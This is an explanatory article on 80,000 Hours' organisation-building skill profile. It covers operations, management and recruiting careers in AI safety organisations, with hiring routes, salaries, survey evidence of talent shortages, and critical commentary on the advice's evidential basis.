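# The 80,000 Hours organisation-building skill profile and its use for AI safety organisations

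## What does the 80,000 Hours profile advise, and whom does it suit?

Organisation-building skills are those used to build, run and improve an organisation, such as operations, management, recruiting, fundraising, accounting and law. The name comes from 80,000 Hours' *Organisation building*, a free online profile that explains why these skills matter, who tends to be good at them and how to acquire them. The profile covers work on any serious global problem, including AI safety.

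80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. Two friends about to graduate from Oxford started it in 2011 and named it after the number of hours in a typical career (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). It has more than 50 staff, and its main funder is the foundation Coefficient Giving. 80,000 Hours counts itself as part of effective altruism, the movement concerned with doing the most good. Many AI safety organisations also grew out of that movement.

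80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016, but for years it spread its effort over many causes. In April 2025, it announced a greater focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). It said it would do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI, but would keep the old material online. Its 2026 strategy concentrates on dangers such as AI systems that seek power, small groups using AI to take control, and AI-assisted biological attacks. The nonprofit still describes itself as neutral between causes, and would change focus if it came to think another problem more pressing.

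Organisations in AI safety and governance try to reduce these dangers. Some do technical research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, some work on laws and international agreements, and some train people to do either. The Safe AI Forum, for example, brings together senior computer scientists and governance experts from several countries to discuss AI risk. It had a team of nine when it advertised for its second operations generalist.

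### The vocabulary

Operations is the work that lets other staff concentrate on their main tasks. 80,000 Hours' *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice for a chief of staff, lists the responsibilities of the organisation's own operations team as human resources, recruiting, finance, governance, legal matters, the office, events, and technology and security. A chief of staff takes work and decisions off an executive so that the executive can do more of what matters most.

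People in the field often divide operations into hard and soft. Hard operations are specialised functions such as payroll, tax, law and human resources, which people from outside the field can often handle. Soft operations are programme management, talent management and general roles, and many people who hire for these roles think they require knowledge of AI safety. A generalist here means someone in a non-research role that uses several organisation-building skills.

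Employers also ask for "context" and "mission alignment", which are easy to confuse. Context is knowledge of AI safety's ideas, organisations and disagreements, while mission alignment is commitment to the organisation's goal. An accountant may have mission alignment without context if they care a great deal about AI risk but don't know how two research institutes differ in their approach to it.

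Arguments about where a person's work does the most good use two more terms. A bottleneck is the input whose shortage most limits what an organisation or field can do. Replaceability is how close the runner-up for a job would have come to doing it equally well. A highly replaceable employee may do excellent work and still add little, because the runner-up would have done nearly the same.

### From the 2018 article to the 2026 review

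The advice grew out of Todd and Duda's March 2018 article, *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism*. The article argued that operations was among the highest-impact work in the movement and tried to clear up misconceptions about it. 80,000 Hours has since revised the article and retitled it *Operations management in high-impact organisations*.

The skill profile followed in September 2023 and was revised that December. It widened the subject from operations to everything an organisation needs to function, and it is one of eight skill profiles, including others on research, policy and communicating ideas. 80,000 Hours' *Our new series on building skills* (2024) explains that too many readers were choosing jobs for their immediate impact and neglecting career capital, meaning the skills, connections, credentials, character and savings that make later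 impact possible. The staff credited part of the change in approach to discussions with Holden Karnofsky, who had written a post about choosing careers by aptitude. Later edits to the profile have been slight, such as replacing the name Open Philanthropy with Coefficient Giving, which is the same funder.

In July 2026, 80,000 Hours published *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a career review for people who already have management experience and might bring it to AI safety. It refers more junior readers to the 2018 article, so all three documents are still in use. They have different purposes, and only the profile makes a general case for the skills.

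### The argument

80,000 Hours begins that case by warning that many charity jobs achieve little. Scared Straight, a programme meant to keep young people out of crime, led them to commit more crime. Other charities do no harm but have little leverage. 80,000 Hours gives the example of knitting jumpers one by one for penguins caught in oil spills when the money could go to cleaning up the ocean.

Some organisations, however, do have an effective programme that could grow, and the rest of the argument concerns them. A well-run organisation can make tens, hundreds or even thousands of people more effective by helping them work together. An employee with the right skills contributes to this either by delivering the programme directly or by building capacity, for instance by setting up the systems that will allow the organisation to hire many more people. Someone who made thirty colleagues a tenth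 more productive would, on this reasoning, add about as much as three new colleagues. (The figures are only an illustration; 80,000 Hours gives no estimate of this kind.)

These skills are also flexible. Nearly every organisation needs them, so someone who changes their mind about which problem matters most, or how to solve it, can still use them. They also pay well in the wider economy, which helps if the person later decides to earn money to donate, or gives up on doing good. In the interview *How the audacity to fix things without asking permission* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that with her experience she could move into AI, biological risk or global health.

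According to the profile, organisations working on problems like AI safety usually hire people who already have some expertise in the problem. Someone without that expertise may therefore find it hard to move into the field, even if their skills would transfer easily.

The last step is the choice of where to work. The problem is probably the biggest driver of impact, in 80,000 Hours' view, and after it the organisation. This follows from the rest, since making thirty people more productive is worth nothing if what they are doing does not work, and worse than nothing if it does harm. The profile offers four tests of an employer:

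- It carries out an effective solution, or one with a good chance of a big impact even though it might fail.
- It has the potential to grow.
- A great team runs it.
- It needs the skills the applicant has.

The employer will usually be a nonprofit, but research institutes, political organisations and companies with a social mission can also pass the tests. The tests are sensible, but an outsider would struggle to apply the first and third. For specific names, the profile refers readers to 80,000 Hours' list of recommended organisations.

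### Generalists, specialists and the signs of fit

80,000 Hours lists fifteen areas of skill, including executive leadership, entrepreneurship, fundraising, people management, recruiting, marketing, communications, finance, law, office management, events and assistant work. Nobody needs all of them, but someone aiming for a leadership post should know a little about several. Law and accounting tend to be separate careers. As a rule of thumb, organisations with under 50 employees hire more generalists, and larger ones need more specialists. *Operations in AI Safety*, a practitioner's account of a year in the work, similarly says that operations generalists are usually found at smaller organisations, in more entry-level posts.

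According to the profile, the work suits people who keep noticing how things could run more efficiently and who dislike avoidable errors. They should be reliable, self-directed and able to keep track of a complicated project. Quick learning and attention to detail also help.

The most distinctive sign of fit is a habit of looking for the cause behind a request. If a colleague asks for access to a shared document, for example, 80,000 Hours hopes the person will grant it and then wonder why the colleague didn't already have access, and whether a better convention for naming or sharing files would prevent the next such request. A better convention, if it works, saves time for everyone who joins later, so the habit matters more as an organisation grows.

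Mac Aulay showed the habit as a teenager. When she was about 15 and working in the kitchen of an Australian chicken chain, she brought in a stopwatch without being asked, timed herself and her colleagues at common tasks, and worked out the fastest way to do each. She later predicted orders from things like the weather forecast, so that shops could match their stock and staff to demand. She told Wiblin and Harris that the system cut staff costs by 30%.

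The 2018 article has a longer list of traits, drawn from interviews with successful operations staff. Besides those already mentioned, 80,000 Hours names there:

- an aesthetic pleasure in systems that run smoothly;
- planning, in the sense of foreseeing steps and problems that others miss;
- prioritisation, because there is always more to do than time to do it;
- calm, meaning enough worry to prevent mistakes but not so much that an emergency becomes overwhelming;
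- clear communication, including the ability to refuse a task and stay on good terms;
- "fit with effective altruism".

That last item combines mission alignment (believing in the movement's values and being motivated by social impact), context (knowing the topics its members discuss) and a social network (knowing its members). Not all the interviewees thought it was as important as 80,000 Hours did, and the 2023 profile doesn't list it among the signs of fit.

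The interviewees also seem to have disagreed about being organised. Carrick Flynn, who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put organisation and reliability at or near the top of the qualities needed, because a manager who hands over a task wants to stop thinking about it. He would take ten slow, steady workers over one who was fast but unreliable. Mac Aulay, whom 80,000 Hours also consulted for the article, told Wiblin and Harris that people often wrongly believe the work requires being highly organised and detail-minded, and that she was neither. She put more weight on creativity, initiative and working memory. They may have disagreed partly because they had different jobs in mind, since some kinds of forgetfulness matter less when redesigning a system than when running the payroll.

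80,000 Hours acknowledges that different roles need different strengths. A chief operating officer, the executive who oversees an organisation's internal running, needs stronger social skills and more ability to build systems. A finance role requires less social skill, but it requires basic quantitative skill and perhaps more conscientiousness and attention to detail. The 2018 article adds that an executive assistant needs an excellent relationship with one person, and that university operations staff need patience with slow bureaucracy.

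Operations roles don't require a background in operations, and 80,000 Hours has known academic philosophers who made the switch. The 2018 article says people should decide based on comparative advantage. Someone who is good at research by ordinary standards may be unremarkable among the people in their community who could take a research job, but may stand out in operations. The article suggests asking hiring managers how one compares with other applicants for each kind of work.

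### Trying the work out

80,000 Hours' *The most useful skills for making a difference* acknowledges that testing one's fit "can be tricky". It recommends starting with small tests: talking to someone who works at an organisation of interest, volunteering for a short project there, or doing an internship. If that goes well, it suggests taking a job and trying it for 2 to 24 months, while being ready to leave if the signs are poor.

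The signs of being on track are mostly those of doing well in any job, such as offers from organisations one would like to work for, a promotion within the first two years, excellent performance reviews and growing responsibility. 80,000 Hours also suggests asking superiors for an honest assessment. A good answer is that one is in the top 10% of people the superior can imagine in the role. A sign more specific to this kind of work is multiplying a superior's time by "over 2–20X", depending on the role.

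That last figure is hard to use because it comes with no method of measurement and its range is enormous. The profile recommends small, fast-growing employers partly because promotion comes more easily there, so a quick promotion at one is weaker evidence of talent than the same promotion at a stable employer. 80,000 Hours adds that a person who misses the milestones may simply have the wrong employer or the wrong boss. That is surely true of some people, but it makes a bad result largely inconclusive. A frank comparison from an experienced manager looks like the most informative of the signs.

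### Where to learn

The ideal first job is at a high-performing organisation that already does important work, but recent graduates often can't get one. These organisations have little time for mentoring, prefer people with a couple of years' experience and some knowledge of the problem, and have few openings because the problems they work on are neglected. 80,000 Hours therefore tells people early in their careers that it can be worth working somewhere with little social impact if the organisation performs well, ideally under a good manager who will teach them. After one to three years of strong performance, they should look for more responsibility, there or elsewhere.

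The profile particularly recommends working at a growing startup. Employees get to try several kinds of work, promotion is quicker, and many of the organisations 80,000 Hours admires are themselves startups. But small companies fail more often, offer less mentoring and are often badly run. In the 2018 article, 80,000 Hours preferred startups with 10 to 100 employees, because smaller ones often have no time to train anyone and larger ones have roles too specialised for someone who wants to learn how the whole organisation works. It also said that people who want to work in effective altruism organisations progress significantly faster if they can join one directly.

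Consulting and professional services rank lower. They teach people how very large organisations work and suit those who want a speciality such as accounting, but 80,000 Hours thinks there are often more direct ways into useful work. It acknowledges that a prestigious corporate job will be the best choice for some people.

Leading AI companies offer good training, an impressive line on a CV and a chance to learn about AI. The profile includes only one sentence warning that an employee's work there might accelerate the risks, and the warning deserves more space. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a separate review for 80,000 Hours, Koehler (2023) judged that the vast majority of roles at these companies probably speed up AI progress, including roles outside research and engineering. Recruiters and operations managers hold such roles. If a good operator really does raise the output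 of a whole organisation, one at an AI company raises the output of whatever that company is building, which is a reason for caution about where to practise these skills.

80,000 Hours thinks a few people should consider founding something early on, if they have an idea that relevant experts have tested and liked, are enthusiastic about that idea and not just about being an entrepreneur, and have a backup plan, since failure is likely. Founders get less feedback and mentoring than employees do, and they build expertise slowly because they split their time among so many tasks. 80,000 Hours suggests checking after six months to a year whether the project can get into a top incubator such as Y Combinator, which funds and trains new companies. Founders who can't get in should consider learning the skills another way.

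### What the advice rests on

The profile cites no study showing that its signs of fit predict success. The 2018 article gives more detail about its sources, which were a 2017 survey of leaders in effective altruism, several talks and articles, and input from 12 people who had done the work, often in senior posts. Those 12 people came from a few closely connected organisations, including the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit.

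The list of traits came from interviews with successful staff, who know what the job involves and probably describe it accurately. It is less useful for predicting who will succeed, because there was no comparison group of people who tried operations and did badly, some of whom may have been just as fond of checklists and smooth systems. The list is best treated as a description of the work that readers can compare with their own inclinations, though they would learn more by trying the work.

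The profile also offers no evidence that AI safety is short of organisation-building skills. 80,000 Hours writes that many organisations have a significant need for generalists, but it gives no vacancy figures or survey results, and it mentions AI safety mainly as an example of a field where employers want prior expertise. The claim that a lack of managers and operators is holding AI safety back comes from the July 2026 review, which is aimed at much more experienced readers.

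## What do these skills do inside an AI safety organisation, and how do people get in?

Some AI safety organisations plan to grow fast. In its July 2026 review, 80,000 Hours cites a nonprofit that planned to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year. The review describes four roles that such growth requires: chief operating officer, chief of staff, recruiting lead, and programme or research manager.

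### Four jobs

A chief operating officer (COO) helps the other leaders decide on strategy, then builds the systems to carry it out, including the management structure, hiring and pay. An expert told 80,000 Hours that the job resembles strategy consulting, except that the COO stays to implement the recommendations. In a small team the COO may personally run a hiring round or an event, though staff or outside consultants almost always handle payroll and tax. If the COO does the job well, new people can join without each taking up much of everyone else's time. For example, staff can use a good handbook to answer a thousand questions as easily as ten.

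A chief of staff's duties depend on the executive. Some sit in on most of the executive's meetings, run the inbox and help think through all kinds of decisions. Others take over one part of the executive's work, such as communications or managing a few employees. One told 80,000 Hours that their work leading a hiring round and drafting public statements mattered partly because it freed the chief executive for more urgent strategic questions. The chief of staff post that 80,000 Hours itself advertised in 2026 involves running the operations team's quarterly and annual planning, and picking up projects that fit nowhere else, such as an initiative to teach staff about AI.

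A recruiting lead gets to know many people in the field, approaches promising ones, and designs and runs the hiring round, including any work tests (tasks that resemble the job). The organisation then hires people it would otherwise have missed. The recruiter can also refer strong runners-up to other organisations.

80,000 Hours also has headhunters who search on behalf of other organisations. In August 2026, De Santis wrote in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* that an AI system draws up a first list from a database of more than 16,000 candidates, and a human refines it. The team had run 187 searches for 79 organisations in the previous quarter, and had helped place more than 40 people since 2025. Roughly half of the people who got the jobs had never been in the database. De Santis calls the breadth and quality of the candidate data the team's biggest constraint, so it still seems very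 useful for a recruiter to know many people.

Programme managers plan and run fellowships, workshops and other events, from the first proposal to measuring the results. Research managers set goals for research projects, keep people motivated, handle logistics and review papers. They need to understand the research, but less deeply than the researchers do.

A programme manager's effect can be quite direct, since the event or fellowship is often what the organisation exists to provide. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who managed operations staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave 80,000 Hours the example of an AI conference that the Future of Life Institute ran in Puerto Rico. He thought it "probably more important than any single piece of research that's happened recently", and said most of the effort had required operational skill.

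### How much can one hire multiply?

Singh, who worked in operations at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued for being a "force multiplier" in a 2018 talk. The claim holds if an operations hire saves colleagues enough time. A hire who recovers a share *r* of the working time of *N* colleagues adds *N* × *r* staff-years for every year they stay. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

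| Colleagues (*N*) | Gain if *r* is 2% | Gain if *r* is 5% | Gain if *r* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 staff-years | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 2 | 4 |

At 5%, the hire matches one extra researcher when there are 20 colleagues and two when there are 40. With five colleagues, the organisation would do better to hire the researcher. This fits the 2018 article, in which 80,000 Hours said operations become dramatically more important as a team grows from five people to more than 30.

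The share *r* probably falls with each new operations hire, because the first one fixes the worst problems. 80,000 Hours reported in the same article that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent more than 95% of their working time on research, and credited the operations team. If that was right, another operations hire could have freed up less than 5% of the researchers' time.

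The formula also leaves out the time spent managing the new hire. If a manager spends a tenth of the week supervising them, the gain at 20 colleagues falls from 1 staff-year to 0.9. An extra researcher would need supervision too, so the comparison may not change much. A bad hire can make *r* negative. For example, if they introduce an expenses system that wastes 5% of everyone's time, an organisation of 20 loses a staff-year.

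The largest omission is growth. Suppose a recruiter's new hiring process lets an organisation take on five good people one year earlier. That adds five staff-years, which is more than any figure in the table, and none of it comes from saving existing colleagues' time. But growth also has dangers. In 2026, the training organisation Kairos announced that it had grown from three staff to 12 since January and wanted 18 by the end of the year. One commenter warned that scaling too quickly could leave its leaders with an organisation they did not know how to steer.

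The same kind of arithmetic can test the skill profile's claim that a good employee multiplies a superior's time by "over 2–20X". Suppose an executive works 50 hours a week and spends 20 of them on the work that matters most. A chief of staff who takes over the other 30 hours of work raises that priority work to 50 hours, or 2.5 times as much. The low end of the range is therefore plausible for a very good chief of staff, but a multiple of 20 would require an executive who had been spending only 2.5 of those 50 hours on priority work.

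80,000 Hours may have meant something looser, such as the work an executive gets for each hour spent delegating. A one-hour briefing that produces 20 hours of good work would then count as 20X. This kind of 20X is much easier to achieve, but it is weak evidence of how much more the executive gets done.

The 2.5-fold gain doesn't count the chief of staff's own hours. If the chief of staff also works 50 hours, and this frees 30 of the executive's, the arrangement makes sense only if an hour of the executive's time is worth at least two-thirds more than an hour of the chief of staff's. This will often be true for the head of a growing organisation.

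### What leaders thought a hire was worth

The 2017 survey behind the 2018 article asked leaders of effective altruism organisations how much they would pay for additional recent hires. Measured in donations, they valued a senior hire over three years at a median of $1.0 million and a junior hire at $0.25 million. The means were much higher, at $7.6 million and $1.2 million, but excluding one extreme answer reduced the senior mean to $3.6 million.

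The survey did not separate operations from research, outreach or management, so 80,000 Hours asked two managers of operations staff what operations hires are worth. Snyder-Beattie said an excellent hire would be near the high end of the survey's results, and pointed out that a typical project manager at his institute raised about $1 million in grants every year. Kyle Scott of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports research on extreme risks, valued a good hire at $300,000 in a junior role and $5 million in a senior one.

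80,000 Hours used these figures to answer the common objection that a committed person adds little by taking an operations job, because people from the private sector could easily fill it. The survey had asked leaders to allow for the possibility of hiring someone else, so the estimates should already exclude what the runner-up would have contributed. They might even be too low, because the runner-up is free to do good work elsewhere. 80,000 Hours explained the high values by saying that few people in the movement had the skill and that an excellent operator is worth far more than a good one.

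The reasoning is sound if the figures are accurate, but they are leaders' guesses, and nobody had to pay the sums they named. The leaders were valuing people they had recently chosen to hire, and the two managers had obvious reasons to think well of operations work. Managers also never see the runner-up in the job, so it is hard for them to estimate how well that person would have done. The benefit to other organisations depends on whether the runner-up stays in the field.

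If a senior operator were worth millions of dollars over three years, employers would probably offer much higher salaries. 80,000 Hours agreed in 2018 that operations staff should earn more, and noted that universities set the pay at some research institutes. The figures are best read as evidence that leaders valued their recent hires highly in 2017. They don't show what an operations hire is worth to an AI safety organisation today.

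### One organisation's growth

80,000 Hours has grown this way itself. In March 2024 it had four full-time operations staff and some part-time ones, and also received operations support from Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed it. By the summer of 2025 it had 35 staff, ten of them full-time in operations. Its *Half-year update* (2026) put the total at 50 in February 2026, 15 of them in operations, its largest team. The operations team planned to exceed 20 by the end of the year, and *Business Operations Associate / Specialist*, a job advert with a June 2026 deadline, described the whole organisation growing from about 55 staff to about 100.

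Part of this growth replaced services that Effective Ventures had provided, because 80,000 Hours became independent on 1 April 2025. The operations team has since had to prepare for the organisation's first audit as an independent body. It also ran a large hiring round in 2025, which brought in four people for other teams and three for operations. It then began setting up a dedicated recruiting function.

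Operations staff made up about 30% of the organisation in both 2025 and 2026. With 15 people supporting 35 others, the team would have to free up about 43% of its colleagues' time to match 15 extra advisers, writers and video producers. That is a lot, but without the team those colleagues would have to do the payroll, visas and recruiting themselves, and the team also does much of the fundraising. The figures show how much of this work a growing organisation chooses to pay for, but not whether output per person rose. In May 2026 Koehler still described staff capacity as one of the organisation's biggest bottlenecks.

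### Why employers want context

Experienced managers often apply for a job that fits their background and get a vague, early rejection. 80,000 Hours says this is often because they lack context, and gives three reasons why employers care about context in senior hires.

Senior operators need judgement because they may have to stand in for the leaders, and the field's aims don't always fit the usual logic of a startup or charity. A team that thinks AI could cause human extinction within ten years will spend money differently from one that expects to be around for fifty. Operators might have to choose partner organisations, plan an approach to donors, or decide how much public criticism to risk in order to move faster.

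Another reason is culture, because people work better and are happier when they believe in the mission. 80,000 Hours made a similar argument for mission alignment in 2018, when it reported that staff who were less interested in effective altruism were much more likely to leave.

The last reason is that training takes staff time. Much of the field's knowledge is unwritten, and busy staff hesitate to teach it. Some organisations now do so anyway, through reading groups, conferences and mentoring. People disagree about how long it takes to acquire this context.

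The requirement varies with the employer and the job. MIRI has a detailed view of AI risk that affects all its work, while the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, has less of a shared view. Well-defined jobs, such as building a human resources or IT system, usually require less context. *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, the announcement of a panel in May 2026, gives the example of Joping Chai, who became people and operations manager at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research after working for a consultancy, an online retailer and the Singaporean civil service.

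### Getting in with experience

According to 80,000 Hours, the ideal candidate has led operations while an organisation grew from a handful of people to 30 or more, or from 30 to 100 or more. Employers also want proof of good strategic judgement in AI safety, which is hard for such people to give before they work in the field. Employers therefore rely on referrals and people they meet at conferences, which is awkward for someone with a demanding job and a family.

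80,000 Hours suggests several ways round this:

- **Courses.** BlueDot Impact teaches the basics of AI safety, and the Centre for Effective Altruism runs a four-day accelerator for people in mid-career.
- **Public writing.** Several hiring managers said they found it easier to advance candidates who had written about AI safety online. A summary of a book or a response to recent news will do.
- **Contract work.** A part-time project lets both sides try each other out at low risk, though the first contract can be hard to find.
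- **Conferences.** A weekend at an Effective Altruism Global conference can include dozens of one-to-one conversations.

It also tells people with the right experience to apply for jobs right away and learn as they go, since work tests and interviews teach applicants about the employer.

Of these, contract work looks like the best evidence of ability, because the employer sees the person doing the job. Writing is a more doubtful test of an operator. A commenter on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* argued that an essay about recruiting might be one of the better ways to show recruiting skill, even though recruiters don't write much. That seems right for showing how someone thinks, but an essay won't show whether they answer candidates on time.

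### Getting in early and moving up

Employers struggle to find experienced managers with context, so many train junior staff and promote them. One expert told 80,000 Hours they would accept several fewer years of management experience from a candidate who could clearly stand in for the organisation's leaders on strategy.

The 2018 article gives several examples of such promotions. Malo Bourgon joined MIRI in operations, became its COO and is now its chief executive. He described the method as trying to "eat" a superior's job by taking over as much of it as possible. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went from academic project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute to executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Carrick Flynn joined the institute as a temporary office manager on a three-week contract and was assistant director of the Centre for the Governance of AI within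 about two years. 80,000 Hours chose these people as examples because they had succeeded, and their organisations were growing rapidly, so a new recruit shouldn't expect the same. 80,000 Hours also warned that moving from operations into research doesn't normally work.

Getting the first job is the harder step. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, an April 2026 post announcing a new training programme, says organisations won't give critical operational roles to untested junior people, who have nowhere to get tested. One organiser of educational programmes commented that many of their best people had started as volunteers who got things done.

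*Concrete generalist projects in AI safety and how to do them*, advice from August 2026, recommends running a university AI safety group, where a student may handle events, strategy and recruitment in a single week. Other routes opened in 2026 when SPAR, which pairs participants with mentors for research projects, added projects for generalists, and the research fellowship MATS added a track for founders and people who want to help the field grow.

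### The Generator Residency

The training programme announced in April was the Generator Residency, run by Kairos and Constellation, a workspace for AI safety organisations in Berkeley. It lasted from 15 June to 28 August 2026. Residents were to spend the first few weeks meeting people and refining project proposals, then carry out a project with a budget and an experienced mentor. The organisers hoped to place most residents who wanted jobs in full-time roles within 12 months of the programme's end.

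*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the first cohort's work. Matt Handzel was chief of staff to the founder of a new organisation and spent most of his time on recruiting. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety, found that new managers typically got no training, and began testing a series of workshops for them. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton organised a three-day workshop for experienced professionals thinking of entering the field. Bryan Sukidi built Talent Commons, a directory that lets organisations share information about applicants who have agreed to this.

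Some of the projects have lasted. Kairos made Talent Commons a new team's first major project. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), updated in November, lists two programmes that came out of the residency: M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive, which introduces technical people to policy work in Washington.

Kairos calls the first cohort successful and is looking for someone to lead the residency, but its announcement gives no placement figures. The organisers' deadline for placing people is August 2027. Even a high placement rate would be hard to interpret, because the organisers chose promising applicants and some, including a co-president of Stanford's AI safety group, already had experience. Many of the projects consisted of recruiting or training people for the field, which is good practice for a future programme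 manager but less so for someone who will run the finances of an 80-person organisation.

The format also excludes some people. Commenting on the generalist's account of trying to enter the field, Emily Marais asked for opportunities that didn't require moving away for months.

### Pay, recognition and routine

Salaries are often good for a nonprofit, but people with the experience that employers want can usually earn more elsewhere. 80,000 Hours offered its chief of staff £93,000 to £121,000 in London and $116,000 to $170,000 in the United States. Kairos offered generalists $105,000 to $145,000, or up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Some of 80,000 Hours' advisers describe such a job as an "impact sabbatical", a few years on lower pay before returning to the private sector.

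Researchers get more acclaim than operators, whose work may be invisible outside the organisation. Colleagues may also take good operations for granted and notice only the mistakes. Much of the work consists of everyday decisions, and at a small organisation even a senior hire may have to do some administration. 80,000 Hours rightly responds that the work still requires analysis and that operators get to see whether their plans succeed, but this may not satisfy someone who wants to spend all their time thinking about AI.

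### Will the work last?

The April post on the talent gap also suggests that AI may automate safety research sooner than most other kinds of work. If so, a young person might get more useful years out of organisation-building than out of research.

But AI is already taking over parts of this work. Applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 within six months, and Kairos responded by automating large parts of its operations and screening. It was hiring for ten roles at the same time, so automation had not yet reduced its demand for people. 80,000 Hours has shifted effort from improving fully automated candidate searches to using AI to help human headhunters, because it thinks a few excellent searches for top organisations are worth more than many good ones. It also expects the human searches to improve the automated tool, so the preference for humans may not be permanent.

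The multiplier argument also depends on how AI changes research. An operator who saves researchers' time adds less if AI systems do most of the research and few researchers remain. But if each remaining researcher directs many AI systems, an hour of their time becomes more valuable, and so does an operator who saves it.

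## Is operations talent scarce in AI safety?

People in effective altruism have reported a shortage of operations staff on and off since 2017. Recent reports are fairly consistent and mostly concern senior staff who also know AI safety. But nearly all the evidence comes from employers, recruiters and training organisations describing their own experience, and the older evidence covers effective altruism as a whole.

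### The surveys of 2017 and 2018

In August 2017, 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people, most of them at a forum in Oakland for leaders of the effective altruism movement. It asked which skills their own organisations needed and which the whole movement needed. Across the two questions, operations tied for fifth with 23 mentions, and good judgement about what matters came first with 41, according to 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017). On the question about people's own organisations, operations tied for fourth with administrators and with mathematicians and statisticians.

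80,000 Hours nevertheless drew attention to operations and administrative work, and said many of the organisations could not hire as many good people for it as they wanted. Todd and Duda's article of March 2018 went further and called operations management one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism. The survey only weakly supports that claim. Respondents had ranked four other skills above operations, and they were naming skills they needed, not posts they had failed to fill. The article also relied on testimony from practitioners, which remains in the current version, *Operations management*. Malo Bourgon of MIRI, for example, said that people who are good at the work often don't realise how few others are, so they assume they would be easy to replace.

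In June 2018, 80,000 Hours surveyed 37 people, again mostly at the Oakland forum. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports that operations came first this time. The table gives the number of mentions across both questions.

| Skill | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 23 | 41 |
| Management | 33 | 37 |
| Generalist research | 33 | 33 |
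| Government and policy | 29 | 30 |
| Machine learning and technical AI | 23 | 30 |
| Administration and assistance | 16 | 14 |

Leaders' opinions seem to have shifted, since operations overtook management and generalist research, which were on the list in both years. Operations' first place is less impressive, because good judgement, which came first in 2017, was no longer an option. Narrower items replaced it, such as the drive to set the right priorities, which got 25 mentions.

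The March article may also have influenced the answers, since the leaders of a small movement had probably read it and three of the respondents worked at 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours treated the result as consistent with the article. Only five of the 37 respondents came from organisations devoted to AI, including the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind.

In April 2019, 80,000 Hours added a note to both surveys warning that the term "talent gaps" had caused confusion, and said it was more useful to discuss which specific skills were holding back work on a particular problem. Readers can't identify those skills for AI safety from either survey.

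### From shortage to plenty and back

By 2020, 80,000 Hours thought the shortage had eased. It added a note to the 2018 article saying that more people in the movement had become interested in operations, partly because of the article, and that employers seemed to find it easier to hire from outside the movement. Several hiring rounds had succeeded, there were fewer openings, and competition for them had increased. 80,000 Hours still recommended the career, and one of its staff said elsewhere that hiring was a bit easier than before but still difficult. After a year of full-time operations work, Nathan (2021) observed in *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations* that people were discussing such jobs less.

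In early 2022, someone who worked in policy suggested on the Effective Altruism Forum that the operations bottleneck was worse than ever, and asked whether others agreed. One person who had recruited for two organisations disagreed, saying they had never seen a bottleneck. Around 2018, a job had drawn at least 50 applications worth reading, and a typical hiring round had two or three highly skilled candidates. By 2022, jobs regularly drew more than 100 applications and about ten such candidates. Both organisations hired remotely, which the recruiter thought might explain why their experience differed.

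A former operations worker at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre in Berkeley, rated the need for each kind of role from 0 to 10. A 10 meant that an employer would pay a $20,000 bonus just to hire someone. Junior project managers got 5, more experienced project managers and chief operating officers 7, people managers 8, and personal assistants and chiefs of staff 9.

A recruiter at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) could easily think of more than ten organisations or projects that had recently reported trouble hiring skilled, committed operations staff. People had asked the recruiter for operations candidates more often than for any other kind.

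A few forum replies can't show how common a problem is, and people struggling to hire have more reason to reply. But the respondents' disagreement narrowed when the sceptical recruiter conceded that unmet demand was probably higher than the original reply had suggested, and that executives and founders were much harder to find than junior staff.

80,000 Hours has since removed the 2020 note from the article, which now says that funding growth in 2021 and 2022 increased the need for operations staff. Its published view therefore changed direction twice in about four years. Claims of scarcity seem to go out of date quickly in this field, and the 2018 figures are a poor guide to hiring today.

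### What AI safety employers said in 2025

Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* also covered the wider movement. In it, 25 people at a leaders' meeting said which skills would be most valuable. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of the available evidence, reports that leadership and strategy came top, but leaves open how far the result applies to AI safety.

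In 2025, Benjamin Todd and Conor Barnes of 80,000 Hours asked people running AI safety organisations about hiring, and 38 replied. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) lists, without counts, four kinds of people who seemed hard to hire: good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI safety.

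By contrast, 80,000 Hours' July 2026 review says that in two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker, organisations struggled most to fill senior posts in management and operations. It lists chiefs of staff, operations directors, chief operating officers and senior managers of people or programmes.

The first of these is probably the 2025 survey. If so, the published results support only part of that summary. Chiefs of staff are on both lists, but Barnes mentioned no other kind of operator or manager. Several respondents thought a short course or fellowship could teach a talented person, or someone with one to three years of relevant experience, enough about AI safety for a non-research job. That is a lower bar than the review describes for senior posts. However, a newsletter leaves out a lot, and the full answers may well support the review.

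The grantmaker's survey is harder to assess because 80,000 Hours doesn't name the grantmaker or give the number of organisations that answered, either in the text of the review or in the version it posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Until someone publishes the results, the survey should count as little more than a report that another organisation had heard similar complaints.

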